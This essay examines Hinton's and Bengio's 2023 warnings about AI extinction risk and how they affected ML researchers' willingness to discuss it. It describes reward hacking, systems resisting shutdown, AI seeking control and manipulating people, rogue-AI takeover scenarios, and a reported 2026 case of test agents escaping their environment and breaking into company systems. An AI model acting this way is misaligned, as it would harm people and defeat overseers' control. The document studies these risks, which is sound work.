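# Hinton's and Bengio's 2023 warnings and the respectability of AI extinction talk among machine learning researchers

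## The two researchers and what changed in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who did much of the founding work on deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 both warned publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Others had argued this for about two decades, but few of them came from machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a loss of control to machines.

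How far did the two warnings make it respectable for ML researchers to talk about these risks? And did AI safety organizations then build their own messages around Hinton's and Bengio's names? Both questions depend on the difference between what researchers believe and what they are willing to say, since a person can worry for years without mentioning it at work.

Hinton began graduate study at Edinburgh in 1972, when most AI researchers thought little of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what networks could learn through backpropagation, an algorithm that measures the error at a network's output and passes it back through the layers to correct the connections.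 In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, and the rest of the field adopted neural networks. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, a large academic institute for deep learning. In 2000 he introduced word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning. His group later developed a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on both ideas, but Bengio said in 2023 that these systems had surprised him.

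The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton and Bengio its 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, together with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. In its announcement, ACM (2019) described the three as part of a small group who had stayed with neural networks into the early 2000s despite general skepticism. LeCun rejected his co-winners' warnings, so the prize alone is a weak argument for them.

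### Why their standing differed

The best-known people to warn of extinction earlier had not made their reputations in machine learning. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), is a philosopher. Eliezer Yudkowsky leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and had worked since 2001 on how to make very capable AI share human aims. Elon Musk is an industrialist. An ML researcher could dismiss all three for not having done the technical work, but could not dismiss Hinton or Bengio on that ground. The Associated Press observed in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) that sounding the alarm about AI had become popular among figures as varied as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but that insiders' concerns were drawing particular attention.

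Both men also had a history of being right when their colleagues thought them wrong. Their warnings were harder to dismiss as a pet cause because they had changed their minds and now doubted the effects of their own life's work. In the 2019 profile, Bengio said that human-level AI might take "a very long time". A reader of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, recalled nine years later that he had asked Bengio about existential risk at a Montreal conference in 2014. By the reader's account, Bengio jokingly asked whether he was a journalist, then said that current AI was still very far from such concerns. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with the printed record.

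Hinton's and Bengio's skill in building neural networks is more relevant to what such networks may soon be able to do than to how governments and companies will behave. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on claims about both.

### One problem, described two ways

Researchers can describe much AI safety work in either of two ways. They can present it as an ordinary machine learning problem and leave out extinction (mainstream technical framing), or they can say outright that AI might kill everyone (candid extinction messaging).

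Engineers, for example, can rarely specify a system's goal exactly, so they train it on a measurable stand-in. If they reward a chatbot whenever human raters approve of its answers, it may learn to write answers that sound right, whether or not they are. In the mainstream framing, a paper on this problem would measure the gap between approval and accuracy, propose a training method that narrows it, and present the result as a gain in reliability.

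In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio discusses wireheading, in which a highly capable AI system finds a way to cheat and obtain its reward directly. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever that stimulates its own brain, and keeps pressing until it starves. An AI system might put the continued flow of reward above everything else, including any rules its designers had added to protect people, and Bengio concluded that this could endanger humanity.

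In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to the US Senate, Bengio (2023) compared setting a goal for an AI system to drafting a contract. No one can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. His present-day examples were a dialogue system that insults its user and a vision system that recognizes Black faces poorly. A few paragraphs later, he described the same difficulty leading to a system that resists being turned off because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Any machine learning conference would accept the present-day examples as a research topic, but researchers risked their reputations by going on to talk about systems that resist being turned off.

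A small study gives some idea of how ML researchers responded to the two styles just before the warnings. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, reported in December 2022 how 28 researchers who had published at leading ML conferences rated introductory texts and talks on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical material by other ML researchers, and repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk. Their favorite was a series of essays by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. One reader of the study objected that Steinhardt made no explicit claim about existential risk, so perhaps the researchers liked safety arguments that left out the alarming part. But they rated a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, almost as highly, and it dealt with existential risk throughout. The study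 cannot show whether people were put off by what was said or by who said it, because it had only 28 participants and the materials differed in author, style and content all at once.

### Cover and its three uses

Cover is the protection a speaker gets when senior figures have already said the same thing. It can give people permission to speak, serve as an argument, or help recruit others, and each of these effects would leave different evidence.

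Permission concerns people who are already worried. For example, a doctoral student might have thought for years that AI could end badly but kept this out of her talks. After May 2023 she adds a slide on extinction, and when a professor looks skeptical, she mentions Hinton. She is no more worried than before, but she now finds the danger easier to talk about. Evidence of permission would be researchers whose private estimates of the risk stayed the same while their public statements changed, and who named Hinton and Bengio as the reason.

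People who cite a researcher's name as an argument treat the name as evidence. The person who posted a copy of *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on LessWrong called it noteworthy because Bengio is "a famous ML expert", and a commenter thought it a uniquely useful introduction because it came "from an AI person instead of an AI safety person". If the name persuades readers, they should raise their estimate of the danger when they learn who gave the warning. The cleanest test would be to give two groups the same text under different names. A reader proposed almost the same test to Gates and Burns, and Gates replied that they would probably lack the money, time and access to researchers to run it.

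Another commenter on the same copy hoped that the two men would "push at least some of their networks of top ML researchers into AI safety". Opinion polls would mostly miss this kind of recruitment, which shows in what people do: colleagues sign a statement after one of the two asks them, students switch topics, and laboratories open safety groups.

An organization's documents can show that it used Hinton's and Bengio's names to make talk of extinction seem respectable. Finding out whether this changed anyone's mind requires evidence from the organization's audience.

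### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model. |
| 29 March 2023 | News breaks of the pause letter, which Bengio signs and Hinton does not. *TIME* publishes an article by Yudkowsky on the same day. |
| 1 May 2023 | The press reports that Hinton has left Google, so that he can speak freely about the dangers of AI. |
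| 22 May 2023 | Bengio publishes *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an argument that autonomous AI systems could do catastrophic harm. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the Statement on AI Risk, one sentence on extinction. Both men sign, as do the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. |
| 25 July 2023 | Bengio testifies before a subcommittee of the US Senate. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. |

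The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilization. The institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no pause followed.

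Bengio's explanation at the time suggests that his extinction warnings did not begin with his signature on the letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He described misuse of such tools by malicious or careless people as very dangerous and likely. He also mentioned AI systems that might turn harmful against their programmers' intentions, as a longer-term risk that deserved study. But he distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, and insisted that harms to people alive today were more tangible. At the press conference for the letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), he spoke of guardrails, audits and robustness, and conceded that six months would not be enough. This was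 close to mainstream framing, but eight weeks later he was defining a "potentially rogue AI" as one that might endanger "even our species".

On that March day, Yudkowsky (2023) explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". The article came up at a White House press briefing. A mass-circulation magazine had thus published a warning of extinction a month before Hinton's departure became news, though it came from a man whom ML researchers could more easily ignore.

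Hinton had not signed the letter, as Fortune (2023) noted in its report on his departure, and this made his appearance in May more notable. The coverage still did not treat extinction as a separate topic. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer in artificial intelligence, resigns from Google* placed him in a "growing chorus of critics" with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, former leaders of Google's AI ethics team, who had been warning about more immediate harms. A researcher who followed the news that week could have concluded that criticism of AI companies had become respectable without forming any view about extinction.

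### Rival causes

The Statement on AI Risk came out exactly six months after ChatGPT and 77 days after GPT-4, so any rise in open talk of extinction during 2023 has several possible explanations. Researchers could try the new systems and draw their own conclusions, and they could watch companies race to release rival products. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's article put the subject in the newspapers before Hinton spoke. Company heads then signed the statement, which may have reassured some researchers and struck others as publicity, and by November a government had called a summit. These events would all fall between a 2022 survey and a repeat at the end of 2023, so comparing the two surveys could not separate their effects.

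Some researchers were also worried before the warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, published on the day of the statement, cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They answered before ChatGPT was released. If a third of the field already thought so, much of the new talk in 2023 could have come from people whose opinions had not changed, as the permission account predicts. But GPT-4 could have prompted them to speak just as easily as Hinton did.

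A harder problem is that the new systems partly prompted the two warnings. Explaining his signature, Bengio wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and cited an unexpected acceleration. In his Senate testimony he called generative AI "the turning point". If ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, it could have changed his colleagues' minds at about the same time, and their new openness would then have followed his warning without being caused by it.

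Junior researchers may also have influenced senior ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bengio's essay gave much of the credit for his concern to David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who, by this account, had talked with him about the problem many times while studying for a doctorate. The claim is secondhand, but if it is right, Bengio's warnings, which seem to have opened the subject to younger colleagues, came partly from a younger colleague who had raised it with him years before.

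## What Hinton said when he left Google

Hinton's departure became news on 1 May 2023, when the New York Times published an interview with him. He had worked part-time on AI at Google for ten years, and CNN reported that he had left the week before. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reported that he had spoken to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that same week, but not what they discussed.

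Hinton tweeted the same day that Cade Metz, who wrote the Times article, had wrongly implied that he left in order to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He told MIT Technology Review that he could not speak this way while Google paid him, and that his praise of the company would be "much more credible" from outside, as the Associated Press reported. Some former colleagues complained that he had spoken up late.

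He gave a fuller account a year later in a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, available as a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He said that talking about the dangers was only one of his reasons for leaving, since he was 75 and had decided to retire then anyway. He had become acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023, and around March he began talking to other people who were scared of it, who encouraged him to go public. The transcript gives one name as "Roger Gross", presumably Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. Krueger is said to have encouraged Bengio in a similar way, so less famous colleagues may have helped prompt both warnings.

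In these explanations, Hinton said he had held back because of his employer. He did not mention ridicule or loss of standing, which a younger researcher would need protection from. He also solved the problem by retiring, which few doctoral students could do. He had already spoken about the risk while still at Google, telling CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

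### Misuse in the headlines, extinction in the talks

Hinton warned that week that programs that generate text and images could produce so many fakes that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also said that AI might take over more than the drudgery in people's jobs, and that "bad actors", some of whom wanted robot soldiers, might use it to manipulate elections or instigate violence. Finally, he warned that machines might become more intelligent than people and take control. This was the only one of these dangers that an ML researcher would have been embarrassed to raise at work.

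The first reports were mostly about misuse. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, attributed Hinton's regret to the difficulty of keeping AI from bad actors, then discussed faked images and lost jobs, but did not mention extinction. CNN quoted Hinton on machines getting smarter than people, but not on what such machines might do. Neowin began with deepfakes before raising the possibility that AI might "get rid of humanity itself". The Associated Press described existential risk as a matter of "hypothetical scenarios" and quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, on the harms AI systems were already causing. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a newsletter item for people who work in machine learning, used the phrase "AI's threat to society".

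*The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) was an exception. It opened with Hinton's belief that AI could wipe out humanity. Lazarus met Hinton for the Spectator, a British weekly, ten minutes after the Times story came out, and Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months.

Extinction became more prominent once Hinton could speak at length. On 3 May he addressed EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told the audience that everyone was "in the same boat with respect to the existential threat". The next day Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and asking, "How do we survive that?" He was not entirely consistent about priorities. In one interview soon after leaving Google, he was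 most concerned about near-term problems such as disinformation. But in University of Oxford's *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, an account of his argument for Oxford alumni, the existential threat outranks fakery, job losses, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cybercrime.

A researcher who read only the headlines of 1 May would have learned that Hinton regretted his work because people might misuse it. Researchers could already discuss that concern without the backing of someone like Hinton. If his departure made extinction easier to discuss, it probably did so through his talks and what TIME called a "flurry of interviews", before he signed the Statement on AI Risk at the end of the month.

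### What he had expected before 2023

Hinton had voiced other worries about AI in public for years. In 2017 he called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2021 commencement speech at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN reported on when he resigned, he described such weapons as "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off".

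Hinton's estimate of when general-purpose AI would arrive changed abruptly. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had thought it was 20 to 50 years away, and that it might now be 20 years or less. He told the Times that his old estimate was "30 to 50 years or even longer". The two versions of the old estimate differ slightly, which suggests that he had never worked it out very carefully.

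He has also been less reliable about dates than about neural networks. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images. "I was wrong," he told Thompson in 2024. He said it would take another five to ten years, partly because medicine is slow to adopt new things and partly because he had overestimated short-term progress. This matters to anyone who relies on his name for a forecast. His reason for changing his mind doesn't depend on his forecasting record, because other researchers can check it themselves.

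### Copies that pool what they learn

At the time, Hinton was trying to find a way to run large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, on about 30 watts instead of megawatts. The brain uses very little power, so he was looking at analog hardware, which, like the brain, computes with continuous physical quantities. While doing this, he became convinced that digital computers have an advantage that no brain can have.

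A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of its connections. Backpropagation yields a gradient: for every weight, how a small change would raise or lower the error. Suppose that engineers make *n* identical copies of a network and feed each one a different part of the data. Each copy yields its own gradient, *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on up to *gₙ*. The computers average these gradients and apply the same correction to every copy:

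new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*) / *n*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The copies began with the same weights and received the same correction, so they are still identical. Each copy's weights now reflect all the data, though it processed only its own part. If a thousand copies each process a thousand different documents, every copy ends up with weights shaped by a million documents. Hinton credited this procedure with the breadth of GPT-4's knowledge.

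People cannot share connection strengths directly, because no two brains have the same wiring and a strength from one would mean nothing in another. They have to use language. "I produce sentences," Hinton told Thompson, and the listener must work out which synapses to change so that they would have said the same thing. He called this very slow and inefficient, whereas digital copies can exchange trillions of bits.

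Hinton compared brain-like analog computers with digital ones in a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, "Two Paths to Intelligence". According to the abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), an analog machine can save a lot of power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. What it learns then works only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails, so Hinton calls the computation "mortal". A younger machine can learn to mimic the old one's outputs, but this is about as slow as teaching a person. Digital machines need more energy and very precise manufacturing, but their owners can copy a network exactly. They can also use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. Hinton had thought for 50 years that networks would improve as they became more like the brain, but he now thought that the digital kind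 was probably far better at acquiring knowledge.

ML researchers could assess this argument with their ordinary tools, and Hinton presented it to them. In July he gave a keynote, also titled *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language models. He promised to recount the history of neural language models, discuss whether they understand what they produce, and compare digital and biological intelligence. The Cambridge abstract ends with the idea that digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us" and does not mention extinction. Judging by their written descriptions, both talks stayed close to mainstream technical framing.

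The argument supports a narrower conclusion than Hinton sometimes drew from it. He claimed at EmTech that whenever one copy learns anything, all the others know it. This is true of copies that train together, but the copies of a chatbot that answer the public normally run with fixed weights, so nothing a user tells one of them reaches the rest unless the company trains on it later. Learning from more text than anyone could read is also not the same as being able to plan and act in the world, and Hinton and LeCun disagree on this. Hinton told Thompson that he thinks AI "really is intelligent already", and that LeCun "thinks a cat's more intelligent".

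### From knowledge to control

A system could know far more than any person and still be harmless, so Hinton gave a second argument at EmTech. He said that sooner or later someone will give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, the intermediate aims that help with a larger one. More control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would soon adopt control as a subgoal. Even if it could not act physically, it could persuade people to act for it, because it would have learned manipulation from novels and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". At worst, he said, humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

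Little of this second argument was new, since Bostrom had discussed at length in *Superintelligence* why AI systems might seek control. Hinton's own contribution was the comparison of digital and biological learning, which made such systems seem closer. A skeptic could accept everything he said about shared weights and still reject his claim about subgoals, which does not follow from his work on neural networks.

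Hinton told the conference, "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't." He thought that stopping AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing.

### More than 50%, or 10 to 20%

Hinton, who had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, later put the chance at 10%, though reports differ on whether he specified a 30-year period. He discussed his P(doom), as researchers call a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, in a question-and-answer session that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published as a video in June 2024. According to a viewer's transcription, about 38 minutes in he put the existential risk at more than 50%, then added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure that took into account "the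 opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20%.

That December a BBC radio presenter asked Hinton whether his estimate of 10% had changed. "Not really, 10 to 20," he answered, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024). The presenter pointed out that this was higher, and Hinton half agreed, saying "If anything." The Guardian reported this under the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), but he had given the same range six months earlier, along with a private figure several times as high. His numbers also don't always measure the same thing, so differences between them over time reflect changes in the question as much as changes in his mind. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a machine-generated summary of another talk, gives a 20% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within 20 years, which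 need not mean extinction.

It can be reasonable to move one's estimate toward other people's. A person whose own reasoning points to 55%, and who gives five well-informed colleagues at 5% the same weight as himself, gets an average of about 13%. If Hinton was doing something like this, 10 to 20% is what he believes after allowing for the chance that he is wrong, and it is the more useful number for a government. But "I don't say that" is about what he chose to say in public. His remark fits both explanations, and he may not have distinguished between them himself.

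This is awkward for anyone who holds Hinton up as a model of candor. He had given up his job to speak freely, and a year later he was still lowering his estimate out of regard for people who disagreed. He did say so on camera, which is more than most people do. But a researcher who privately puts the risk above 50% and looks to Hinton for support will mostly find him cited for 10 to 20%. If younger researchers also lower their estimates to match his, and he has already lowered his to allow for theirs, all of them can end up stating a lower risk than their own reasoning supports. Hinton could avoid this by giving both numbers each time and briefly explaining the difference.

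### From the Nobel Prize to the Capitol

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Neither Bengio nor LeCun, who rejects the warnings, has a Nobel, so the prize set Hinton apart from his fellow Turing Award winners. In his *Banquet speech* (2024) he warned of new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims, and then of the "longer term existential threat" of digital beings more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said.

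He has also tried to recruit researchers to work on AI safety. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he advised young researchers to compare how many people work on making AI better with how many work on keeping it under control, and to ask where they could make the most impact. In a newspaper column that Today in the Markets reposted, he suggested that 30% of AI researchers should work on safety, up from about 1% at the time. He was heartened that younger computer scientists were taking existential risk seriously, but he accepted that there was no scientific consensus. He quoted Max Planck's gloomy remark that science progresses one funeral at a time, which suggests he did not believe he had won over his own generation.

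By September 2026, younger specialists were giving such warnings too, and Hinton was supporting them. After a senior alignment scientist at Anthropic warned of the danger, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This figure was at the bottom of his usual range and far below the one he gave METR.

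On 16 September (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*), Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders had convened the meeting and had also invited Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity research had escaped their controlled environment and broken into the company's systems. Hinton called the incident a "little Chernobyl".

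When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He meant the time left to set up safeguards, and was not predicting extinction within a year. He told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and said, "We need to slow down." In 2023 he had thought it naive to expect anyone to stop. By 2026 Congress had bills to consider, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. One would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous systems, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people.

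Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% had no basis in science or research, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知*. Hinton replied in an October interview with the Guardian, which Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* reported. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." The bus comparison explains why a figure of that size should worry people, but not where it comes from. Hinton has no equivalent of a bus company's crash records, only his judgment and that of the people he has talked to.

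In another Guardian interview, before a documentary about him and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was shown, Hinton denied being a doomer. He thought AI could still bring "a wonderful future", though people might have been better off never developing it. He expected a larger accident that year or the next, such as an attack that shuts down the financial system for a week. He also backed a proposal by Finland's president and 32 other countries for compulsory testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, as Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reported. In the film, according to the Romanian version in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it to the full for this cause. In Portfolio's stronger Hungarian version, he feels obliged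 to sacrifice his professional reputation completely.

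## Bengio's 2023 case that AI systems could go rogue

Hinton made his case mostly in talks and interviews, while Bengio published his on his website in May 2023. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* sets out the argument in numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims, so that readers who disagree can say exactly where. Bengio began by acknowledging broad agreement on regulating AI to prevent discrimination and disinformation, but wrote that AI scientists had "profound disagreements" about losing control of powerful systems. He also wrote that no system dangerous enough to escape human control existed yet.

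### From the brain to a rogue machine

Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to "a large fraction of humans", and perhaps to the whole species or the biosphere. The definition includes systems that could cause disasters well short of extinction. It also includes systems that never hurt anyone, because they only have to be capable of such harm.

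His first hypothesis was that human-level machine intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. He argued that anyone who rejects this must believe either that human intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it cannot be reduced to computations that other hardware could run.

His second hypothesis was that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. One reason, which Hinton was also giving that month, was that digital copies can pool what they learn. Another was that a computer can read the whole internet fairly quickly, while a person takes in information through narrow channels. Bengio acknowledged that evolution had given brains built-in tricks for learning that AI systems still lacked. But a brain has to run on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips for training language models draws about a million watts.

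He drew three claims from these hypotheses:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals. Engineers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success, and they would only have to combine this with superhuman ability.
2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
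3. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to ensure alignment, a match between an AI system's goals and what people intend.

The first hypothesis is the least controversial of the three, and Bengio reported a scientific consensus on it. The second claim is close to true by definition, as he said. A system smarter than everyone could harm people if its goals do not guarantee their safety. The third claim is also only about what could happen, so a skeptic could accept all three and still think the danger negligible.

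The argument therefore depends mainly on the second hypothesis, on the difficulty of alignment, and on whether anyone would build such a system and let it loose. Bengio cited "over two decades of work in AI safety" as evidence that alignment is difficult. A reader on LessWrong accepted his conclusion but was surprised by this argument, because very few people had worked on the problem during those decades. The criticism is fair, since a small group's failure over twenty years is much weaker evidence of difficulty than a large field's would be.

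### Deliberate harm, and goals that go wrong

Bengio began with the simplest route to catastrophe, somebody building a rogue AI on purpose. A few people in any society want to kill on a large scale, out of hatred, delusion or a sense of injustice, but they rarely have the means. A nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise, and destroys one city or region. If the recipe for a rogue AI were public and the hardware cheap, one such person might be able to cause a catastrophe. Bengio doubted the safeguards of the time because users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. He thought this route alone justified massive investment in policy and research.

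He described the unintentional routes as less well understood. An army might tell an AI system to destroy an enemy's computer networks, and the system might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. A system told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions did not clearly define harm. In both examples the harm comes from a subgoal. Competition could make such accidents more likely, because thousands of developers try small changes to their systems, the more powerful versions spread, and those versions may also be more autonomous and better at deceiving people.

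Bengio compared a misaligned AI system to a corporation. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but this is hard to measure, so it tells them to maximize profit within the law. Some companies find loopholes, lobby to change the law, or pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than complying. An AI system could be better at finding loopholes than any company, and it would not need employees, who can object or resign.

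The LessWrong reader who was surprised by the argument from two decades of work also questioned the climate example. The reader argued that language models already seem to understand much of what people leave unsaid, so a future system would probably know that nobody wanted the virus, and the hard part would be making it care. Bengio accepted a version of this the following month in a second essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, writing that an AI system may understand what people want without doing it.

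A year later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* explained the loophole problem more exactly. In its account, engineers give a system a main goal *G* and an approximate safety specification *S*, probably in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve *G* while satisfying every interpretation of *S*, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation of *S* that fits the wording but not the purpose. By this reasoning, better systems can be more dangerous because they are better at searching.

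Bengio thought a ban on autonomous AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be "a good start". He also wanted international treaties. So that fewer people would want to destroy humanity, he wanted mental health care and education for everyone, far less wealth inequality, and an end to war. These social proposals follow from his first route to catastrophe, but ML researchers have no special knowledge of how to achieve them. He noted that some people saw the risk as a reason to consider a global dictatorship with constant surveillance. In an early copy of the essay, he only urged readers to find paths that would not destroy democracy. He later added that a dictatorship would not work, because a government with that much power would concentrate on keeping it.

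### Would other AI systems protect people?

One forum reader thought Bengio had left out a step. By the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, he argued, other people will probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI systems of their own. The rogue AI would then have to defeat a humanity aided by those systems, which people in 2023 did not have. The reader said this was the most common objection he heard from skeptics who thought human-level AI was possible.

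He also suggested ways to repair the argument. Alignment might be so difficult that nobody could trust the defending systems. Attack might be easier than defense, so that an AI able to destroy the world would arrive well before one able to protect it. Or careful people might hold off on building powerful systems while a reckless group went ahead. Another reader mentioned that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an argument published in 2022, had already included a separate step on whether misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe.

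The *FAQ* has such a step. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation did not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
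- D: even if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50% gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. If the same person becomes 90% confident in the defenses, the risk drops to about 4%.

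If a midsize company could afford such a system, it seems very likely that somebody would misuse one. The term in brackets is then close to 1, and the risk is roughly P(A) × (1 − P(D)). The risk therefore depends about as much on defense as on progress in AI, though Bengio had said almost nothing about defense in May. His statement D also refers only to "existing defensive measures", so it doesn't fully answer the forum objection, which was about defenders that nobody has built yet.

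Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This is true if misuse is unlikely to begin with. But if a million people have access and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a catastrophic instruction, someone almost certainly will. Restricting access to a thousand people lowers the chance to about 1%, a hundredfold reduction rather than a thousandfold one.

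Bengio answered the objection more directly elsewhere in the *FAQ*. He agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems would help against a rogue one, for example by detecting pathogens or strengthening cybersecurity. But people would first have to make those systems safe, and he would not rely on them alone. He worried most that someone would discover a better algorithm, scale it up, and get a sudden jump in intelligence. For a time that system would have no equals, even if humanity had many weaker ones on its side. Its operators would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and he wanted those operators to be international bodies without commercial or national interests.

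The argument about a jump answers the objection only if AI improves in leaps. Bengio conceded that if progress is slow enough, society has a chance to adapt. In his essay a year later, he gave a reply that does not depend on a jump. A rogue AI could choose a weapon that favors the attacker. Bengio thought biological weapons were a prime candidate, since an attacker can develop them in secret and release them all at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human armies seldom use them because a pathogen may infect the side that released it, but this would not deter an AI whose goal was to kill everyone.

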